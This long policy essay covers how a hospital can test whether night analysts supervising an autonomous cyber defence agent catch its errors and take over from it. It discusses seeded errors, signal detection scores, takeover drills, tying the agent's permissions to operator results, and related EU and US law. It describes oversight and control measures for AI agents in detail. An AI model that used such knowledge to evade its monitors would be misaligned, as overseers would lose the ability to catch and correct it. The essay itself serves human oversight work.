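To find out whether the night analyst would catch the agent making a mistake at 2:40 a.m., the hospital has to give analysts mistakes to catch and measure how they respond. After a year of training, it will have an attendance record for each analyst and a log of every request they approved, but neither is evidence that the analyst would catch the mistake.

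### Approval counts and training certificates

The number of requests an analyst approves doesn't show whether people have meaningful control or only what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal" control. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 requests in a year, and ten of them are wrong. A careful analyst refuses 20 requests, including eight of the wrong ones. A careless analyst refuses 20 at random and probably misses all ten wrong ones. Both have approved 9,980 requests.

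Passing a certification course doesn't show that someone will do the job well months later. American airport screeners need 40 hours of classroom training, 60 hours on the job and a pass in certification tests before they start work, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. They must also pass a review every year. Yet in 2015 undercover government teams got weapons or explosive materials past airport screening in 95% of attempts, according to a 2017 Good Morning America report. Poor equipment or procedures may explain some of those failures, but nobody could have predicted them from the screeners' certificates.

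### Five better measures

| Measure | How the hospital can get it |
|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors caught | Place deliberate mistakes among the agent's outputs and count how many the analysts stop |
| Share of correct actions wrongly overridden | Investigate refusals and reversals afterwards, and count the unjustified ones |
| Time to notice and stop a bad action | Run a drill and start the clock at the agent's first wrong action |
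| Unaided performance | Give analysts solved cases without the agent, and compare their scores with those from before it arrived |
| Accuracy in predicting the agent | Show analysts recorded incidents and ask what the agent will do |

Some of these numbers also belong in a contract. In Boardman and McNeish's example requirements, a system must give trained operators "[sufficient time]" to understand and act, and enough information to predict its behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]". Each project is meant to replace the bracketed phrases with measurable criteria, and Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to involve real users. The hospital could replace the first phrase with "ten minutes" and the second with "nine out of ten incidents".

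The hospital should report the slowest times as well as the median. If analysts stop a faulty agent within three minutes in eight drills but take 40 minutes in the other two, the median is three minutes or less, even though the hospital would have been in trouble in the two slow drills. If an analyst never notices the fault, there is no time to record, so the drill has to count as a failure rather than be left out of the results.

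Prediction scores need a baseline. If the agent takes no action on 90% of alerts, an analyst who always predicts "nothing" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the agent. A fairer test would use equal numbers of incidents in which the agent acted and incidents in which it didn't.

### Telling good actions from bad, or just objecting

An analyst who objected to everything would catch every seeded error, so the first two measures have to be used together. Signal detection theory is the standard way to combine them. It describes tasks in which people pick out a signal from noise, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that monitoring an AI system is one of these tasks. Here the signal is a wrong action by the agent.

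The theory separates two things. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well a person tells wrong actions from correct ones. The criterion, *c*, reflects how much evidence the person needs before objecting. If *H* is the share of wrong actions that an analyst stops and *F* is the share of correct actions that the analyst overrides, then

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A higher *d*′ means better judgement. A negative *c* means the analyst objects readily, and a positive *c* means the analyst is reluctant to object.

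Suppose three analysts each review 100 actions in an exercise, of which 20 are wrong.

| Analyst | Wrong actions stopped | Correct actions overridden | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Carla | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2.6 | 0.0 |

Ana and Ben are about equally good at telling wrong actions from correct ones. Ana's catch rate is much higher because she objects more often. Carla catches as many errors as Ana with a quarter of the wrong overrides. Ben probably needs to hear that it is all right to object, and both he and Ana could learn from how Carla investigates. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence its users require.

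The formula gives no finite score if an analyst catches every error, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half to the number caught and one to the total number of errors, so 14 out of 14 becomes 14.5 out of 15. The paper also counts it as a false alarm when someone refuses an action that breaks no written rule, and says the person should raise the matter with whoever has the authority to decide. At the hospital, an analyst who phones the records engineer before deciding hasn't overridden anything, so the test needs a third answer, "ask somebody", with a time limit.

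How readily an analyst *should* object depends on how common errors are. According to the same paper, the best policy is to object when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong action as from a correct one:

(correct actions ÷ wrong actions) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, the threshold in the exercise is 80 ÷ 20 × 1 ÷ 100 = 0.04, so an analyst should object at the slightest doubt. On the live network, where perhaps one action in 1,000 is wrong, the threshold is 999 × 1 ÷ 100, or about 10. Ana's 32 wrong overrides may have been sensible in the exercise, but overriding as readily on the live network would be ruinous. An exercise is therefore a reasonable test of sensitivity, but the hospital has to measure readiness to object where errors are rare.

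### How many seeded errors are enough

If an analyst catches a share *q* of errors, the chance of catching *n* in a row is *q*ⁿ. An analyst who catches 81% of errors would catch 14 out of 14 only about one time in twenty. So an analyst who catches all 14 has shown a catch rate of at least about 81%, at 95% confidence. In general, a perfect score on *n* errors shows a catch rate of at least 0.05^(1/*n*) at the same confidence.

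The table assumes that an analyst reviews 60 requests a shift, works 12 shifts a month, and receives one seeded error in every 100 requests, or about seven a month.

| Catch rate to show, at 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed, none missed | Seeded errors needed, one missed | Time for one analyst, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 2 months |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 4 months |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 8 months |
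| 99% | 299 | 473 | 3½ years |

Showing a 95% catch rate takes 59 catches in a row, and the supplier may well have replaced the agent's model before the eight months are up. Good analysts can also easily fail the test. Someone who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row, and someone who catches exactly 95% has a 5% chance. Failing the test therefore does not mean that an analyst's catch rate is below 95%.

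Small teams usually deal with this by pooling their results. The hospital's six analysts would together see 59 seeded errors in about six weeks. If each catches ten out of ten, the team has shown an average catch rate of at least about 95%, although each analyst alone has shown only 74%.

Pooling test results can hide a weak analyst. If five analysts catch 98% of errors and the sixth catches 60%, the average is 92%, but two in five errors get through whenever the sixth is alone at night. Pooling can also hide a weakness that the whole team shares. A team that stops 40 out of 40 wrong requests but finds only 11 out of 20 missed attacks scores 85% overall, which doesn't describe either ability. And if all six analysts see the same ten errors, their 60 results are good evidence about how they handle those ten errors but much weaker evidence about any others.

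A sensible compromise is to use the pooled figure to judge whether the arrangement works, report it separately for each kind of error, and use individual results mainly to decide who needs coaching. An obvious outlier still deserves attention, because an analyst who catches 95% of errors will miss three or more out of 14 only about 3% of the time, while one who catches 70% will do so 84% of the time.

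### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have seeded errors for decades using threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener immediately finds out whether they caught or missed it, and the system records the result. Missing the image harms nobody because the object isn't really in the bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a false threat to about 3% of bags. The airport also tested screeners by sending people through with real prohibited items. Screeners who were better at spotting the false threats were more likely to catch the real items. Those one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the average screener's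 odds of passing one of these tests. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the false ones, so someone who catches 90% of false threats may not catch 90% of real ones.

Even an airport has trouble showing screeners enough false threats to score them individually. Buser and colleagues cite a common recommendation that a score with consequences for a person should have a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 false threats per screener. In the last half-year it took 324, partly because nearly everyone was scoring well by then, and 82% of screeners saw fewer than that. The hospital's analysts, with about seven seeded errors a month each, would see about 42 in half a year.

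The method may also improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't. In their own experiments, students searched for rare letters on a screen. In one, adding trials with a known target raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 69% to 74%, mainly, it seems, because students came to expect targets more often.

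Seeding errors probably makes analysts watch more closely, which is good for security but makes their usual performance harder to measure. If the hospital's agent is wrong once in 1,000 requests and the hospital seeds an error in one request in 100, errors become 11 times as common. The hospital benefits from the extra vigilance all year if it seeds errors all year, but a one-month test will overstate how well analysts catch errors in the other eleven months.

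The benefit is also narrow. When all of Becker and colleagues' extra trials contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Seeding wrong laptop disconnections probably won't help analysts notice a quiet intruder, so the hospital has to seed missed attacks too.

People may also become more willing to object. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search images for simulated tumours. They compared having two people check each image with having one person check it after extra images with known targets had raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. With the extra images, people found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with tumours from those without was about the same. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but their students made too few for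 the researchers to calculate *d*′, a measure of that ability. The hospital should therefore track wrong overrides from the day it starts seeding.

### When operators recognise the seeds

Seeded errors are a poor test if operators spot them because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners images from their airport's system. About one false threat in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. These flaws raised the overall catch rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out images of simple, uncluttered bags had a much larger effect, lowering the catch rate by about ten points.

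If the same holds in a SOC, designers should worry more about seeds that are too easy than about seeds that look fake. The best source of realistic seeds is probably the agent's own past mistakes, with the names, times and machines changed. Each seed should appear only once per team, because analysts talk to each other. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the catch rate rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had just got used to the images. The hospital can check for this by asking analysts what made them object. A good answer points to evidence, such as "the maintenance schedule shows a conversion", rather than "it looked like one of the tests".

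### Seeding errors without doing harm

An airport can add a false bomb to an X-ray image without touching the bag. Seeded errors at the hospital should likewise change what the analyst sees without affecting the network. In approval mode, the hospital can insert a false request to disconnect the records server and block the command that the approve button would normally send. If the analyst approves the request, the server stays connected and a message explains the test. Microsoft's phishing trial was similarly safe because analysts judged copies of old emails.

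Veto mode is harder to test because the agent acts before the analyst can judge, so a seeded error would actually suspend somebody's account. The hospital should run those tests on its simulated network, or on a spare computer and a made-up account that no ward uses.

The analyst's response to a seeded attack can also do harm. An analyst who believes the attack is real may wake the head of IT, disconnect a live server or ignore a genuine alert while responding to it. One person outside the shift should know about each seed and be able to call it off, and the system should stop adding seeds when the queue grows or a real incident begins. The supplier must also leave seeded cases out of the agent's training data.

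The opposite danger is that analysts dismiss a real attack as a test. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false threat. Screeners who find a false threat have to examine the same bag again without it. The hospital should copy that rule and have analysts re-examine the original records without the seed once the message reveals it.

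### Takeover drills as tests

Seeded errors test whether analysts notice a mistake, and a takeover drill also tests whether they can respond to it. The agent stops or goes wrong on the simulated network, and one analyst, working alone, has to notice, stop it if it is still running, undo its actions and protect the most important systems. The scenarios can be the same as in the training exercises, but the analyst gets no hints and doesn't know which fault is coming, and the hospital sets the pass mark beforehand.

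Drills take too long to run enough of them for good statistics. If an analyst passes three out of three, we can be 95% confident only that their true pass rate is at least 37%. But a single failure can be informative, because the observer can see the cause. If an analyst can't reconnect the server because the agent suspended the only account that could do it, that one drill is enough to show that the hospital has a problem.

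The people who train the analysts shouldn't also assess them. In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration found that results from one of its covert tests of airport screeners were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably higher than the screeners' true performance, according to the Government Accountability Office. The agency hired a contractor to run independent checks. The hospital could swap examiners with a neighbouring hospital at little cost.

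### Changing the agent's authority

Test results matter only if something happens when they are bad. The hospital should write down in advance which result changes which permission.

| Result | What changes until analysts pass a retest |
|---|---|
| An analyst can't restore a suspended administrator's account | The agent may not suspend those accounts on that analyst's shifts |
| Analysts take 30 minutes to stop a run of wrong laptop disconnections | The agent's limit falls from 20 laptops an hour to 10 |
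| Analysts approve seeded requests to disconnect the records server | The agent may only block single accounts from writing to it, and a disconnection also needs the records engineer's agreement |
| Analysts can't predict what a new version will do | The new version stays on the simulated network |
| Analysts override many correct actions | The agent keeps its authority, and the hospital looks at its training and displays |

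At a limit of 20 laptops an hour, a faulty agent can disconnect ten in the 30 minutes before analysts stop it. If the hospital can tolerate losing only five, the limit has to be ten an hour (five laptops ÷ half an hour). If analysts cut their response time to 15 minutes, the limit can return to 20 an hour.

Narrowing the agent's authority shouldn't automatically mean switching to approval mode. If analysts have just approved several bad requests in a test, sending them more won't protect anyone. It is better to remove the agent's permission to take the action, limit the action's scope or bring in somebody with independent information.

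Kott would probably object that an agent should have more freedom, not less, if its supervisors perform badly. That could be right for a fast, reversible action where the agent has a good measured record, and restricting the agent does leave the hospital more exposed to real attacks. But if the hospital gives the agent that freedom, it is choosing full autonomy for that action and should say so, instead of listing a night analyst as the safeguard.

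Lohn and colleagues call for thresholds of capability and trustworthiness, matched to the risk of an agent's decisions, that the agent must reach before an organisation authorises it to act. They suggest that the thresholds might also vary with the threat, like the US military's DEFCON alert levels. This is a sensible basis for the table above, but their thresholds and six test requirements cover only the agent. For example, an agent with a working stop button would meet the requirement about terminating the system even if nobody on the night shift knew when to press it.

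Britain's ARCD programme has developed a test process with a similar gap. QinetiQ, the independent evaluator, measured how well an agent kept missions running on a simulated military network, how well the network recovered from attacks, and whether the agent did damage when there was no attack. But QinetiQ lists teamwork between agents and human operators as an area for further work, along with frameworks for deciding whether to accept an agent.

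GAO found the same omission in US airport security. The screening agency had rated its body scanners without counting how well operators resolved the scanners' alarms, even though the scanners' effectiveness depended on the operators as well as the technology. GAO recommended measuring the two together, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed. For the hospital, that would mean setting two thresholds for each permission, one for the agent and one for the analysts on duty, and granting the agent the permission only if both are met.

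Operators' scores also determine which fallbacks are realistic. Lohn and colleagues mention that a defender might slow its network or switch to fully manual operation during an attack, so that people can keep up. The hospital can include these fallbacks in its plans only if its analysts have shown that they can protect the records server and the operating theatres without the agent.

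## What law and policy require of operators and their employers

If the hospital runs these tests, it will do so by choice. The main European and American rules require some employers to train their security staff or teach them about AI, but none clearly requires an employer to ensure that the operators of a cyber defence agent remain able to step in. The rules that come closest were written for other kinds of system.

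### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with safeguards that suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article also lists what those people must be able to do, and the list would work well for overseeing a defence agent.

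| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | What this would mean at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | The analyst knows that the agent never encountered a records conversion in training |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The analyst opens the maintenance schedule even when the agent is confident |
| Interpret the output correctly | The analyst knows how often a 90% score turns out to be right |
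| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The analyst can reconnect the records server |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | The analyst can stop the agent without leaving the network undefended |

Article 14 names a psychological bias, which few laws do, but awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Analysts in the phishing trial over-trusted the agent even when they knew its error rates. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.

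Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This covers most of what the night analyst needs, but it does not cover time unless "support" includes having enough colleagues on shift.

(The Act's own use of "operator" is confusing here. It means a company, such as a provider, deployer or importer. The analyst is only a "natural person" to whom the deployer assigns oversight.)

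Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the law's most consequential change. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

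The Omnibus may also narrow Article 14 for AI in some of those products. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. Article 26 is not among the articles it can limit.

### Why these duties probably miss the hospital's agent

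The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's defence agent. The exclusion doesn't cover a hospital's use of the same product.

The hospital's agent still has to count as high-risk, and it probably doesn't. The Act's infrastructure category covers "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it doesn't list hospitals.

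A power company is on the list, but its defence agent would probably also fall outside the high-risk rules. Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as those that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres. Components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The recital doesn't explain this exclusion, but one likely reason is that every malware scanner in a power station might otherwise need the full high-risk paperwork.

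The exclusion may not hold, because it appears in a recital, which helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a safety component can be one meant to prevent harm to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. An agent that can wrongly disconnect a power station's control system seems to fit the second half of that definition. The exclusion is also limited to components used "solely" for cybersecurity, which doesn't describe an agent that restarts pumps as well as blocking intruders. An agent that scores employees' behaviour to find disloyal staff might be high-risk under the Act's employment category.

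Until a court or regulator decides otherwise, most employers will presumably follow the recital as written. They would then need competent, trained overseers with authority for an AI that controls a data centre's fire alarm but, oddly, not for one that can take the whole data centre offline.

### AI literacy

Article 4 does cover the hospital, because it applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in general. It has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Employers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among the staff who operate and use their systems. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, and under the new text they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

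*EU AI Act* (2026), by the AI education platform AI Campus, welcomes the duty's survival and describes the change as pragmatic. Employers must still consider what their staff already know and the context in which they use the system. A short online course might therefore be enough for a ward clerk who uses a chatbot, but it would be hard to defend as the only preparation for an analyst who supervises an agent at night.

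Still, the hospital could comply with Article 4 even if its analysts missed every seeded error. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply. An example about a security team would help, since the article doesn't mention stopping a system or working without it.

### Cybersecurity training under NIS2 and DORA

The EU's cybersecurity laws approach the problem from the other side. They require training in security but don't mention supervising AI agents.

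NIS2 is a directive on the security of important organisations, including most hospitals with at least 50 staff. It places its strictest duties on members of the management body, who must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training themselves, and who can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. For other employees, Article 20 only requires governments to encourage employers to offer similar training regularly. Article 21, however, requires an organisation's security measures to include cybersecurity training and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. A regulator could reasonably ask a hospital that relies on a defence agent to include the agent's operators in that assessment, but the directive doesn't explicitly require this.

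A 2024 regulation under NIS2 sets more specific requirements for certain technology companies, including those that run security operations for others. They must identify the employees whose jobs need security skills, train them regularly and check whether the training works. If the hospital hired an outside company to watch its network at night, that company's analysts would have a clearer right to training than the hospital's own analysts.

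DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It makes security training compulsory for all employees and senior managers, at a level that suits their jobs. A bank should therefore give the analyst who supervises its agent more advanced training than it gives a cashier.

DORA also requires some financial firms, chosen by their regulators, to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers on the firm's live systems, and the defenders don't know it is a test. If the firm uses a defence agent, the test should show whether the agent and its operators can together stop a capable intruder. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring evidence of control. But the testers attack the firm's network and don't have to make the agent wrong, slow or silent. If the agent stops the attack by itself, the firm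 learns nothing about its operators.

American hospitals have similar general duties under the security rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The rule requires security training for the whole workforce and a plan for continuing critical work in an emergency. Like NIS2, it doesn't mention supervising AI agents.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The American armed forces have a policy close to what the operator of a defence agent needs. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, distinguish what the operator has to do from what the system will do, show the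 system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The directive then excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The first version, from 2012, had the same exclusion in slightly different words.

Neither version of the directive explains why it leaves out autonomous cyberweapons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, gave a reason in his book *Army of None* (2018). The drafters didn't think the subject was unimportant, but they expected that agreeing on any policy about autonomy would be hard enough, and that adding cyber operations would bring in so many more offices that they might finish nothing. That may have been a good reason to postpone the subject in 2012, but the 2023 revision left it out again.

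A better argument for keeping network defence out of this directive is that disconnecting your own laptop isn't a use of force. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so deleting the cyber exclusion alone would probably not bring a purely defensive agent under it.

Speed is a weaker argument because the directive already covers autonomous weapons that protect bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Such a weapon does not need the special approval by senior officials if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects such as missiles, but the requirements for training and understandable controls still apply. A policy for cyber defence could copy that arrangement by approving the agent quickly and still requiring full training for its operators.

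### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

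Most of the public argument has been about weapons. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to warn of the risks of a rapid update and to ask what the Pentagon would do if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently already dropped the requirement for human judgement.

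The 2023 text of the directive allows weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, provided that they pass the required reviews. A defence official overstated the human role when telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Congress is considering its own rules, but they wouldn't obviously help the operators of defence agents. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would protect people's ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force. It defines force as kinetic, meaning physical, so it doesn't appear to cover an agent that suspends accounts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee wants to extend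 the directive to mission planning. That would at least set a precedent for applying it to software that isn't itself a weapon.

Other parts of the presidential memorandum matter more for network defence because they cover AI across the national security agencies. They require AI systems to be controllable, defined in the memorandum as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A military unit therefore cannot rely on the supplier to switch off a faulty agent unprompted, so it is more important that the unit's own operators can.

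The memorandum also orders a training curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, so that relevant staff can use AI according to the rules and understand its capabilities and limitations. This is the closest the United States comes to requiring training for military operators of defence agents, and it is consistent with the Pentagon's plan to make AI a basic part of cybersecurity training. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to test whether staff can take over from an AI, which is a different skill from understanding its limitations.

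### Guidance from national cyber agencies

Guidance can be more specific than law because agencies can revise it more easily. On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to monitor their agents continuously. It also suggests considering simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including not doing them at all.

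A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD’s ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* lists reduced accountability among the risks the guidance covers. It also reports that the guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually. At the hospital, this would mean letting the agent disconnect office laptops long before letting it act on the records server.

The guidance is mainly about keeping AI agents secure, whatever their job. Someone who supervises an agent that defends a network also faces the problem that mistakes and attacks can look alike. In December 2025, American, Australian and other agencies published guidance on AI in industrial control systems that is more relevant in some ways, because it covers staff education, human oversight and safe failure. But no national agency seems to have issued guidance in 2025 or 2026 specifically on supervising autonomous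 cyber defence. An agency could fill this gap fairly cheaply by publishing takeover drills and a recommended way to report the results.

### Who answers for a harmful action

Suppose the agent asks to disconnect the records server during a conversion, and the analyst approves. While the server is offline, a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. The hospital's log contains one line about the decision, "Approved, 02:44, night analyst".

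In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a person who had little control over it. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the plant had sent the valve an instruction to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had been working from this misleading panel.

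The hospital's one-line log would produce the same kind of story.

| What contributed to the accident | Who could have changed it | Is it in the log entry? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had never encountered a records conversion | The supplier | No |
| The threshold for the records server was too low | The head of IT and the engineer | No |
| The request showed a serial number instead of the server's name | The engineer | No |
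| The analyst had four minutes and two other alerts | The head of IT | No |
| The analyst pressed "approve" | The analyst | Yes |

Even if the log shows that the analyst made a mistake, the patient would normally claim against the hospital, because in most countries employers are liable for their employees' mistakes at work. The supplier may be liable too. New EU product liability rules, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the supplier was careless. The rules don't cover the hospital's own lost income, so whether it can recover that depends on its contract with the supplier.

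But an analyst who is not held liable in a lawsuit can still be fired or prosecuted. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American accident investigators blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

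This case is a useful test of Elish's idea because the driver did stop watching the road. A person can be at fault and still receive more than a fair share of the blame.

The Pentagon holds "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software, responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool, an official told NOTUS. This is right in that software can't be held accountable, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the operator and the chain of command. If an officer sets the agent's limits and a junior analyst has four minutes to review its requests, the officer has most of the control.

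A fair investigation would start with the knowledge, time, means and authority the analyst had. Drill results would also help. If analysts usually refuse such requests in drills, and this one ignored a maintenance schedule on the same screen, some blame is reasonable. If nobody on the team ever passes the drill, the hospital knew that its safeguard didn't work. Unfortunately, managers therefore have a reason not to run the drill, because a record of failures could be used against them in court.

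### Should training be compulsory?

One reason for a legal duty to train operators is that the employer doesn't bear all of the harm from their mistakes. The hospital's training programme costs about $52,000 a year. If the hospital pays the full $500,000 cost of a wrong disconnection of the records server, the programme covers its costs by preventing one every nine and a half years. If the hospital pays only $100,000, and patients and other clinics bear the rest, the programme has to prevent one every two years. A hospital that looks only at its own budget may therefore reject training that would benefit society overall.

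Skill loss is also hard to see from outside. Patients can't tell whether the night analyst could run the network without the agent. A legal duty would also protect training hours, which employers presumably cut first when the budget is tight.

Cost is a serious objection for small organisations, because much of the work doesn't shrink with the team. On the same assumptions, the hospital spends about $8,700 a year on each of its six analysts. A clinic with one analyst, one engineer and a head of IT would spend about $17,000 on its single analyst, even if it ran each exercise only once. It might give up its defence agent to avoid the duty, and be less safe as a result.

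Making training compulsory by law raises two problems of timing. If the law forbade the use of an agent until everyone had finished a course, the network would have less protection in the meantime. The law also changes slowly. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but its oversight duties for stand-alone systems will first apply in December 2027. A compulsory syllabus from 2024 would by now be teaching analysts about agents that are no longer in use.

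There is also little evidence for any particular syllabus, and a badly designed legal duty to train operators could do harm. If the law required only a certificate, employers would buy the cheapest course that provides one. After an accident, the certificate would also strengthen the case against the analyst by showing that they had been trained on automation bias.

These objections apply mostly to compulsory courses, and less to a duty to show, before an agent may take high-impact actions, that the people on shift can notice and reverse a wrong action. The employer could choose how to train for that. The duty would grow with the agent's permissions, so a clinic whose agent only blocks outside addresses for half an hour would have little to prove. A small organisation like this could also buy supervision from a security company that already has to train its analysts under NIS2, though it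 would still need someone who knows which of its machines patients depend on.

To keep managers from avoiding drills, the law could bar the use of a failed drill as evidence of negligence if the employer acted on the result. Regulators should probably start with hospitals, power companies and other organisations whose mistakes hurt outsiders, and publish the results before extending the duty to others.
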